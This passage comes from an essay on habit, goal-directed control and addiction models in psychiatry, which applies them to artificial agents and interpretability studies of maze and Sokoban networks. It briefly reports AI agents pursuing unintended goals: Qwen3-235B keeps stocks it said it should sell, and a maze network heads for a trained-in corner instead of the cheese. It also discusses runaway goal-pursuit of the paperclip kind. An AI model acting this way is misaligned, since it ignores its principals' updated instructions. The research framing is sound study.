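A low w doesn't show whether goal-directed control is weak or habit is excessive, because w is the goal-directed share of control and falls in either case. In the mixture model, goal-directed values drive choice with strength β × w, and model-free values do so with strength β × (1 − w). The rat with a w of 0.8 and a β of 5 therefore has strengths of 4 and 1. Its w falls to 0.5 if its goal-directed strength drops from 4 to 1, or if its model-free strength rises from 1 to 4.

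The table shows how often each rat would press lever A, which brings food worth 1 before devaluation and 0 afterwards. Lever B brings water worth 0.4 throughout.

| Rat | Goal-directed strength | Model-free strength | w | Presses A before devaluation | Presses A after devaluation | After devaluation, with the model-free system silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 95% | 27% | 17% |
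| Weak planner | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 77% | 55% | 40% |
| Strong habits | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 99% | 69% | 17% |

Both altered rats press the useless lever too often, so both would fail a devaluation test. The weak planner is also less consistent before devaluation, but tiredness or distraction can have the same effect. Silencing the model-free system distinguishes the two rats much better, because it restores normal behaviour in the rat with strong habits but leaves the weak planner pressing A 40% of the time. Nobody can do this cleanly in a patient, so the human evidence is less direct.

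### Compulsivity in large samples

In 2016, Gillan and colleagues gave the two-step task online to 548 members of the public, who also filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. The main score measured how much the effect of a win on the next choice depended on whether the player had reached the win by the likely route. The analysis separately estimated the simple tendency to repeat whatever had won, so the score reflects the strength of model-based influence more than its share of the total influence.

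The score was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms, after adjusting for age, gender and IQ. This result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant when the researchers fitted the full learning model. They then tested another 1,413 people and found the link with both methods. Symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsivity were also associated with lower scores, but symptoms of depression, apathy and anxiety were not.

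People often have several of these problems at once. A statistical analysis grouped all 209 questionnaire items into three dimensions without using the task results: anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thought. Only the last predicted weaker model-based choice, which was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase in that dimension.

Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, then tested 285 patients, of whom 111 had OCD, 82 had generalized anxiety disorder and 92 had both. The patients with only generalized anxiety disorder were the comparison group because they share the worry and distress of OCD but not the compulsions. A diagnosis of OCD did not predict model-based scores (p = 0.18), but self-reported compulsivity did (p = 0.003). When both were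 included in the same analysis, the diagnosis contributed almost nothing. This may be partly because a graded scale carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Without a healthy group, the study can't show that people with OCD plan normally.

The patients also took a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes. If compulsive people have unusually strong habits, they should keep using the old rule after the change. But compulsivity was significantly linked only to other errors, not to these perseverative ones (p = 0.14). That fits weak goal-directed control better than excess habit. However, the more compulsive patients also did worse on a test of abstract reasoning, so poor planning may be just one part of a broader difficulty.

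The link with compulsivity has been replicated, but it is small. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, combined five data sets with 4,990 people, including the 1,413 from 2016. The dimension of compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought predicted weaker model-based choice in all five, and did so better than nearly all of the 7,665 alternative dimensions the researchers generated from the same questionnaires. Its average effect size (Cohen's f²) was 0.014, or about 1.4% of the variation left over after the other predictors. Without the 2016 data, the figure was about 1.1%. With an effect this small, there must be many very compulsive people who plan well, as well as many poor planners with no compulsions. Claire Gillan is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

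### Can practice alone produce a habit?

Testing the excess-habit account properly requires a way to produce habits in people and measure their strength. Long training is enough to produce habits in rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in 31 people, who were less sensitive to devaluation after three days of pressing keys for snacks than after one. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). The last two closely copied Tricomi's.

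| Task | People | Less training | More training | Evidence that extra training weakened sensitivity to devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Inconclusive (p = 0.062) |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.0 to 1 against |
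| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | 3.7 to 1 against |

The odds are Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without a training effect. Odds of 4 to 1 are only moderate evidence. But the results all go against a clear effect of practice. Even in the inconclusive experiment, the group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with half as much. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other.

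If 33 trials don't produce a measurable habit in healthy people, the patients' extra presses in the shock task may not show unusual habit learning. de Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed habits during the longer training, but only the volunteers had enough goal-directed control to override them. In the earlier points task, patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response produced which reward, but not with their knowledge of which response went with which picture. A brain-imaging study of the shock task also linked the extra presses to an overactive caudate, a region associated with goal-directed control. It found no difference in the putamen, a region associated with habit. But studies of Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence provide some preliminary evidence that habit circuits are involved.

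The excess-habit account could still be right. Laboratory training is short compared with years of checking a gas fire, and one diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that did produce more habitual behaviour with longer training. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards.

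Other new methods have had mixed results. The other standard test of habit changes whether an action produces its reward, instead of what the reward is worth. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test did no better. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a one-hour task that measures the effect of practice separately from control, which the debate needs. But the first experiment excluded about half the participants and the second about 30%, and nobody has yet compared the task's results with symptoms.

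The two-step task doesn't fill the gap, because its model-free score doesn't seem to measure habit. In two earlier studies that de Wit and colleagues cite, people with higher model-based scores did better on a devaluation test, but model-free scores didn't predict performance. In the app experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. 1 − w is therefore a poor measure of habit strength.

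### What a low two-step score can mean

A low model-based score doesn't necessarily mean that someone plans badly, since planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports simulations in which the best possible model-based player won 55.7% of rounds and a simple model-free player won 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. A person who stops planning in this task may have correctly decided that it isn't worth the effort.

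Akam and colleagues also showed that a player can appear to plan without doing so. Suppose left usually leads to the pink screen and right to the blue one. A player could learn a fixed rule of going left after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and right otherwise. When this player goes left, lands on blue by chance and wins, it switches to right, just as a planner would. Its choices depend only on the last round, so an analysis of earlier rounds can distinguish it from a planner. A more sophisticated player tracks which screen has been producing more wins and always makes the choice that usually leads there. Its choices look very like a planner's, even though it never works out the consequences of its actions.

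Akam and colleagues doubt that this explains most human results, because people usually play only about 200 rounds and know the structure of the task from the start. Those reasons don't apply to an artificial agent that has practised the task for thousands of rounds and found its own way of playing, so a high w in such an agent could reflect a very good habit.

Mistakes can also happen in the other direction. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) added a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave players a reason for the unlikely transitions. The journal article that followed, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), reports that with fuller instructions people made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. Their simulations show that someone who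 plans with a wrong picture of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. Less information had the opposite effect in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, where 21 people who didn't know which feature of their first choice mattered showed a model-free influence but no detectable model-based one.

Compulsive people might therefore score low because they misunderstand the task more often, which the link with abstract reasoning makes plausible. Gillan and colleagues controlled for IQ in 2016, but IQ is only a rough substitute for checking what each player believed. The electrode experiment is less open to this objection, since it takes little reasoning to understand that an electrode is no longer on your wrist.

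It is also unclear whether w is a stable trait. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) analysed 554 people aged about 14 to 24 who did the task twice, roughly 18 months apart. Estimates based on choices alone had poor stability, but they improved substantially with the addition of reaction times and more trials.

Poor reliability makes w a bad basis for judging one person, and it also makes real correlations look weaker than they are. A measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If w had a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaire 0.9, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.12, which is about what Fox and colleagues found. The true correlation may therefore be stronger than the one they measured. This correction doesn't help if w measures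 something other than planning, such as how well people understood the instructions.

### Knowing without acting on it

"Weak goal-directed control" can mean that a person fails to learn what their actions lead to, or that they learn it but don't use it. The points task suggested a failure to learn. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, found a failure to use what was learned when they weakened the link between an action and its reward. According to the summary in *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, patients reported that their actions now had less effect, but did not adjust their behaviour properly. Patients in the earlier prediction task showed the same gap between knowledge and behaviour.

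Fox and colleagues note that weak model-based planning doesn't improve when treatment succeeds, so it may make people vulnerable to compulsive disorders without directly driving the symptoms. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026), a broader review of 178 studies, concludes that inflexibility in OCD seems to come from several brain networks interacting badly, not from a fault in any one of them. The eight tasks it examines don't include devaluation or the two-step task, so it doesn't settle whether compulsive behaviour reflects weak goal-directed control or excess habit.

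Excess habit is thus too uncertain to support a claim about machines. A better starting point is the narrower finding that an agent can register, and even report, a change in what its actions achieve without adjusting its behaviour enough. Qwen3-235B may be an example, since it named the stocks it should sell but kept them. If its goal-directed control is weak, silencing whatever favours the old stocks should help only partly, as it did for the rat with weak planning. If its practised tendency to favour those stocks is too strong, silencing that tendency should restore nearly normal trading.

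## Can valuation or planning itself become too strong?

Research on compulsivity describes nearly the opposite of the fault that worries AI theorists most, in which an agent's goal-pursuing part takes over. Bostrom's paperclip machine, an example of this fault, plans very well and pursues one goal at the expense of everything else, whereas people with compulsive symptoms tend to plan too little.

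In the mixture model, a rat with a w of 1 passes the devaluation test, so strong planning isn't a fault in itself. A high w does harm only if something else is wrong too. Suppose the rat's planner never updates U(o) and keeps valuing the food at 1. With β at 5, the rat presses lever A 95% of the time. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat will look for another way to get the food, while a rat acting from habit would keep pressing. Planning can also do harm by taking more time than the answer is worth.

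Some psychiatric conditions may be examples of valuation or planning becoming too strong. In addiction, the value a person places on a drug seems to grow too large. In chronic worry, planning seems to go on too long or to serve a goal that no longer matters. Mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, may involve inflated expectations of almost everything, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

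### A value that keeps rising

Learning normally stops once a stored value matches the reward, because the prediction error is then zero. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine carry this error, and many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if a drug produced an error that learning could never cancel. In the notation used earlier, his formula is roughly

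δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

D is the drug's direct effect on the dopamine signal, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error never falls below D, however well the user knows what to expect.

Suppose a rat can press one lever for food and another for cocaine. Each press gives an ordinary reward of 1 and leads to no later reward. The learning rate is 0.1, and D is 0.5 for cocaine. The first press raises the food lever's value to 0.1 and the cocaine lever's to 0.15. The food lever's value then levels off at 1. The cocaine lever's value passes 1 on the eleventh press and gains 0.05 with every press after that, since 0.1 × 0.5 is the smallest step the formula allows.

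| Presses | Food | Cocaine, if the drug only adds D to the error | Cocaine, if the error also can't fall below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

The value grows without limit because the error has a floor. Extra dopamine alone would not have this effect. If the drug only added 0.5 to the error, the value would settle at 1.5, where 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in a real brain, and also tried a version in which each dose made rewards and drugs 1% less effective. In that version the values stayed finite, and the simulated users behaved much the same.

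As the drug's value grows, a fixed cost matters less. A cost of 0.5 removes half the food's value, but only about a sixth of the value cocaine has reached after 50 presses. In the simulations, higher costs reduced drug-taking about half as steeply as they reduced work for natural rewards. The simulated users still responded to price and would give up the drug for a large enough alternative, which fits the finding that people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is more money. The model also predicts that price matters less the longer someone uses the drug. By contrast, the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh benefits over time but discount the future, predicts about the same sensitivity to price for drugs as for other goods.

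Redish's model explains how the "corrupted value" fault could arise. After about 50 presses, the cocaine lever reaches 3, the inflated value used in the earlier example of drugged food. The model doesn't describe one subsystem dominating another, because it has only one learning system.

### Testing the error that never reaches zero

The model predicts that blocking will not occur with cocaine. In blocking, a tone already predicts food, and the experimenter adds a light alongside the tone. The animal learns little about the light because the food arrives as expected, which leaves no error to learn from. With cocaine, the error never falls below D, so the light should gain value too.

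Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found ordinary blocking with cocaine. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports this result and a second failed prediction. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, any dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

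Redish defends the model by arguing that most animals that take drugs never become addicted, so it may apply only to the minority that do. This is reasonable, since most rats stop taking a drug when getting it involves too much effort or punishment. But the defence also protects the model from almost any failed test, unless researchers can identify the addicted animals by a measure other than the test itself.

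Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, looked for such a minority among 134 rats that received either food or nicotine. They chose nicotine because it increases the brief bursts of dopamine thought to carry the error, whereas cocaine mainly slows the removal of dopamine already released. After training, the rats could press a lever to switch on the second cue. Rats trained with food showed blocking, with 69% of presses on that lever if the first cue had been uninformative but only 59% if it had already predicted the food. Rats trained with nicotine showed no sign of blocking, with figures of 55% and 57%.

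This is only weak support for Redish, although Jaffe and colleagues took it as support. The difference between the food and nicotine patterns was not significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group clearly pressed more than chance for the second cue, and if the rats hadn't learned about that cue, there was no learning to block. The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did work for the second one, making 74% of their presses on its lever. They may have escaped blocking, as Redish argues, or they may respond strongly to anything associated with nicotine.

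The model did better with its prediction that experienced users would show two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have measured both bursts in rats, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addictions, describes human tests as less conclusive. It also points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can be addictive, although people become addicted to gambling too.

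Later models drop the assumption that the drug's prediction error never reaches zero. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use, and allows for blocking. So the idea that drugs distort learned values has held up better than Redish's formula.

### Addicts who plan

Someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs has to plan the robbery, perhaps competently, rather than act out a well-practised habit. This is the closest human parallel so far to the worry about AI, because the person's ability to plan is intact and serves a goal the person has come to value too highly.

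Addiction doesn't always work this way, however. Redish, Jensen and Johnson argued in 2008 that it is a symptom that many different faults in decision-making can produce. Four people might smoke for four different reasons:

- One overvalues nicotine because of its effect on dopamine.
- Another lights up from habit, even while knowing better.
- A teenager plans to smoke because he wrongly believes that it will make him attractive.
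- The fourth knows the risks, but cares very little about anything that will happen in twenty years.

Correcting the teenager's belief might be enough to stop him, but would do little for the first two. Imagining specific future events in detail might help the fourth, and there is some evidence that this exercise reduces drug use. *The computational psychiatry of reward* (Moutoussis, Story and Dolan, 2015) describes a related fault in which a drinker gives too much weight to the relief from drinking and too little to how awful they will feel when the alcohol wears off.

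The framework explains why no single test should identify every addict, but almost any pattern of drug use will fit one of the faults it lists, which makes the theory harder to refute. In their reply to critics, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), Redish and colleagues acknowledged that no one had yet shown whether the list would help identify and treat different groups of patients. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further and suggests that the field's models may not match the experience of addiction at all.

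Many addicts say they want to stop but can't, and overvaluing the drug doesn't by itself explain this conflict. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) models it with several levels of decision, from abstract plans ("get the drug") down to individual movements. Each level helps train the one below. The drug adds a bias every time a value passes down, so the lowest levels overvalue the drug most.

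In the simulation, the reward is worth 10 and a later punishment is worth −16, so the drug's net value is −6. Suppose the top level estimates this correctly and the drug adds 2 to the estimate at each level below. Four levels down, the estimate is +2. After long practice the lower levels take control, as habit does in the uncertainty theory, so the person takes the drug even though their own planning gives it a negative value. The model fits findings in rats, where dopamine responses to cocaine cues appear first in the ventral striatum and later in the dorsolateral striatum. But it describes habit overriding planning, so it is not an example of planning becoming too strong.

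A result from Serge Ahmed's laboratory suggests that an animal's systems may value the same drug differently. When each successive dose requires more lever presses, rats will press more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. But most of the same rats choose saccharin when offered both. Redish suggests that habit controls behavior in the first test and planning controls it in the second. A minority of rats choose cocaine over saccharin, and these are the rats that will also cross an electrified floor to reach it.

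### Planning for a threat that has gone

Worry is repetitive thinking about what might go wrong, while rumination dwells on present or past distress and its causes. *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression* notes that both tend to keep a person upset without solving anything. Planning involves simulating what might happen, and one computational account treats chronic worry as simulation that is no longer constrained by experience.

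Suppose someone thinks they have a 10% chance of being humiliated at a party. With a learning rate of 0.1, one uneventful party would lower the estimate to 9%. If they stay at home, they don't get that evidence. They may, however, imagine being humiliated, and their mind may treat each imagined case as weak evidence. If an imagined humiliation counts a tenth as much as a real one, ten of them raise the estimate to about 19%. They then have more reason to stay at home and more to worry about.

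Depression may involve a similar loop. People in a low mood find it harder to imagine enjoying things, so they go out less and have fewer chances to find out that they would enjoy themselves. Experiments support parts of these loops, such as the link between anxiety and how easily people imagine bad outcomes, but they don't show that the whole loop drives either illness. The worrier's main problem may be the imagined evidence, and the planner that uses it may be otherwise normal.

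*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can stop planning around a threat when told it doesn't count. The 192 participants chose between two actions, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials, a gold circle won a point and a black one had no effect on the score. On the others, a black circle lost a point and a gold one had no effect. The goal changed on about 42% of trials, and the screen displayed the current values throughout each choice so that participants didn't have to remember them.

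Participants often kept avoiding black circles when these were harmless, but they were much better at ignoring gold circles when these were worthless. Sharp and colleagues call this continued avoidance "goal perseveration". It differs from ordinary habit because participants kept track of which action was more likely to produce a black circle as the chances drifted, and adjusted their actions to avoid it, even though the instructions meant that this goal no longer applied.

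This is better evidence of a misplaced goal than of excessive planning. Sharp and colleagues think perseveration saves effort, because a person who always avoids black circles doesn't need to keep switching goals. In their simulations, though, an agent that switched goals properly earned about 40% more than one that never switched.

People who reported more chronic worry seemed to perseverate more on avoiding punishment, but people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms or physical symptoms of anxiety did not. The analysis was exploratory, and Sharp and colleagues call for larger samples. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, a review, interprets the result as planning to avoid threats even in a safe environment, and suggests that the two-step task may be too simple to reveal such problems. That could explain why anxiety symptoms had no clear link with model-based scores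 in the large 2016 online study.

### Mania and a shift in every value

In mania, people often sleep very little, start ambitious projects and spend or gamble recklessly. One explanation is that they expect too much reward. Suppose a business idea would bring in 1 and cost 1.2, for a net value of −0.2. Someone who expects twice the true reward would value it at 0.8 and go ahead. This would be excessive goal pursuit in a fairly literal sense, though it would affect many goals at once.

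A more speculative theory explains both mania and depression through valence, here meaning a signal that marks each thought as worth keeping or dropping. A thought with positive valence stays in mind, and if it is a thought of doing something, the person does it. When valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. If nearly every thought gets a negative signal, even standing up takes great effort, which resembles depression. If nearly every thought gets a positive signal, the person acts on ideas they would normally reject, which resembles mania.

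For example, suppose phoning a friend has a valence of 0.6, tidying a drawer 0.2, and betting a month's wages −0.5. Subtracting 0.8 from each makes all three negative, so the person does nothing. Adding 0.8 makes all three positive, including the bet. Both shifts preserve the order of preference but change how many options the person rejects, so this theory predicts scattered activity in mania rather than devotion to one goal.

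The two explanations differ over actions that bring no reward. If the effort of a pointless chore subtracts 0.3 from its value, doubling its expected reward of zero leaves the value at −0.3, and the person still won't do it. A general shift of +0.5 would raise the value to 0.2, and the person would do it.

The valence theory is not backed by an experiment of its own. The argument for it is that the symptoms predicted from a proposed brain algorithm closely resemble known disorders. It is also supported by the fact that a night without sleep can briefly relieve severe depression, which is easier to explain if many judgements depend on one signal than if the person has to relearn each of them. But a temporary change in energy, or in how unpleasant effort feels, could also explain the relief.

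### What a dominant goal-pursuer would do

None of these conditions shows that planning can become too strong while everything else works properly. In the strongest examples, planning is directed at an overvalued or cancelled goal, or relies on imagined evidence. Tests on an artificial agent should therefore look for these faults separately, because they should produce different behaviour.

| Possible fault | Response to costs | After the goal loses its worth | Deliberation |
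|---|---|---|---|
| An error signal that can't reach zero | Grows weaker with each further reward of that kind | Pursuit continues, and the value may keep rising | No change expected |
| A cancelled goal still in use | No change expected | Pursuit continues, and the agent adapts its methods | Less than proper switching needs |
| Runaway simulation | The agent pays too much to avoid rare harms | Avoidance continues while imagined threats outweigh experience | Long, often with no action at the end |
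| Inflated reward expectation | Too weak for every rewarding goal | Pursuit stops if the reward is plainly zero | Short, with rash choices |
| A general upward shift in valence | Too weak even for pointless tasks | Pursuit may continue | Short, with few ideas rejected |

In the first row, if the cocaine lever's ordinary reward fell from 1 to 0 but the drug still produced its dopamine signal, the formula would keep adding 0.05 to the lever's value with each press. An artificial agent could behave like this only while it was still learning. If its developers froze its learned settings after training, any inflated value would have to come from training and would not grow with use.

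An experimenter could easily vary the cost by charging the trading agent a rising fee for every low-emission stock it kept after the switch to profit, and recording when it sold. But being willing to give up a lot for something is not a fault in itself. People will give almost anything for oxygen, and Redish mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who went on writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag. The agent's behavior should again be judged against its written instructions. The test should also include a direct choice between a low-emission stock and a more profitable one, since the rats' preference for cocaine depended on how the experimenters measured it.

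Persistence is harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps its green stocks may not have registered the new goal, or may have registered it and given it too little weight. Moutoussis and colleagues illustrate a similar ambiguity with a person who likes two buttons equally, although one delivers jellied eel four times in ten and the other six times. This person may be unable to work out the odds, or may not care about jellied eel. Qwen3-235B had stated the new goal, so in its case a failure to register the goal is less likely.

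An agent stuck in endless planning might also keep its old stocks, because it would go on forecasting and never trade. The experimenter could limit the number of steps it may take before each decision. If it then sold the stocks, the long deliberation was the problem. If it still kept them, the experimenter could change the companies' emissions after the switch, so that the old green stocks became heavy polluters and other equally unprofitable stocks became clean. An agent still pursuing the emissions goal should sell the new polluters and buy the clean stocks, while one acting from habit should keep the stocks it already had.

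## Do trained agents contain subsystems that could fall out of balance?

An agent can only be out of balance if it has parts. Rats do have them, since damage to different brain regions can weaken their habits and their planning separately. To show the same for an artificial agent, a researcher would need to pass three tests of separability:

- Locate the subsystem by finding the components that carry its value, goal or action tendency.
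- Silence those components and show that one function disappears while others survive.
- Strengthen them and show that behaviour shifts in the direction the subsystem favours.

The first test, finding information inside the network, is the easiest to pass and provides the weakest evidence. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the agent's next move, from the network's internal activity. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. Silencing part of a network can also mislead, because a behavior can depend on a part that doesn't control it, just as a car needs its fuel line to move even though the fuel line doesn't determine the route.

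### Parts by design

Some agents pass all three tests because someone built them from parts. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people a habitual controller and a goal-directed one. The habitual controller looks up actions in a memory of cues and responses. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to predict where each action would lead, and scores the result. An arbiter takes a weighted average of the goal-directed score, Q, and the strength of the habit, H, as in the mixture model, and picks the action with the highest total. The goal-directed weight, w, falls as the simulated person becomes more stressed, depleted or mentally loaded. Setting w to 1 removes the influence of habit. Suppose someone is writing a report when their phone lights up. Writing has a Q of 0.9 and an H of 0, and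 picking up the phone has a Q of 0.3 and an H of 0.8. With w at 0.7, writing totals 0.63 and picking up the phone totals 0.45, so the person keeps writing. If stress halves w to 0.35, the totals become about 0.32 and 0.63, and the person picks up the phone.

Other designs also have separable parts. A game-playing agent may combine a planner, which searches a model of the game, with a learned policy that suggests moves immediately, and its builders can switch off the search. An agent with a separate learner for each drive, such as hunger and thirst, can lose one learner and keep the rest. But a separate component in a design isn't necessarily a subsystem in the relevant sense. In an actor-critic agent, for example, the critic only helps to train the actor, so deleting it after training doesn't change the agent's behavior.

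Subsystems can also be partly designed and partly learned, when a designer divides the network and training determines what each part does. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review, describes a network with two pathways. Training pushes one to stay simple, so it learns a default policy, while the other learns when to depart from the default to reach a goal. On the two-step task, the default policy produced the pattern of choices usually taken as model-free, and the goal-serving policy produced the pattern usually taken as model-based.

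### Planning learned by a model-free rule

Most trained networks have no such boundary, so any parts would have to form by themselves. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang et al., 2016) reported an early hint that they might. A model-free, actor-critic method was used to train a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so can remember earlier steps. The network learned a version of the two-step task in which each first choice led to its usual screen 75% of the time. One screen, picked at random at the start of each episode, paid out 90% of the time, and the other paid out 10% of the time. The trained network's choices looked entirely model-based.

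In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex is a system of this kind. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), slow model-free training gives such a network a second, faster way of learning that works through the network's activity, without further changes to its connections.

The only intervention in the two-step experiment was to withhold the reward signal from the network's input, which reduced its performance to chance. This shows that the network used its rewards, but not that it planned. Wang and colleagues themselves point to an alternative that Akam and colleagues had raised, in which a player only tracks which screen is better and follows a fixed rule for reaching it. Tracking the better screen would be easy here, because a single win at the start makes the odds 9 to 1 that the winning screen is the good one.

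This simpler reading has some support. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports experiments in which the activity of such networks acted as a running belief about the hidden state of the task, and suggests that this explains their model-based behaviour. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, a simulated brain circuit that combined such inference with ordinary reward learning reproduced the choices of animals. A fixed rule worked for Wang's network because the transitions never changed. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version of the task in which the transitions sometimes reverse and a cue signals the reversal. A single fixed rule would fail there, although a network could still learn one rule for each cue.

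One network may also learn several strategies. *Been There, Done That* (2018) added a memory for past episodes to a similar recurrent agent. The agent's choices suggested that it used these memories in a model-based way, alongside two strategies based on gradual learning from recent rewards. But this evidence also comes from choices, and a statistical analysis of choices can find three influences even if the network computes them all together.

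### Redirecting a plan

Evidence from inside a network is better. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of it. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

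The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes appeared to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to search.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally chose the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.

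| What they redirected | Success, by layer of the network | Success with random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The route of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The effect is large, although results varied a lot between random patterns. The agent therefore passes the tests of location and strengthening. But these interventions only swapped one plan for another, so they don't show that planning is separable. Planning can only dominate if the agent has another way of choosing. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to switch planning off and find that something else, such as quick habitual moves, still worked.

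### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that is closer to a real case of competition. The network comes from the same research as the agent that collected useless keys. In training, the cheese it was rewarded for reaching was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

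Three distances, including the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese in 82% of mazes, while always guessing that it would was right in 71%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the walking distance. The agent was therefore more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than the walking distance alone would suggest, which is reminiscent of Pavlovian approach.

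About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activity laid out like the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent more reliably, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues hadn't found.

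Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without the cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if it wasn't there. Adding the difference didn't make the agent any more likely to go for it. A similar edit for the corner drew the agent there when added, but didn't keep it away when subtracted. The researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen that of the corner at the same time, without either edit interfering with the other.

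Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so what looks like two separable goals may have a simpler explanation. The 11 channels may hold the network's information about where the cheese is, while whatever makes cheese attractive is somewhere else. Similarly, a blindfold would stop a hungry rat from walking towards food across the room without making it less hungry.

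### What language-model agents represent

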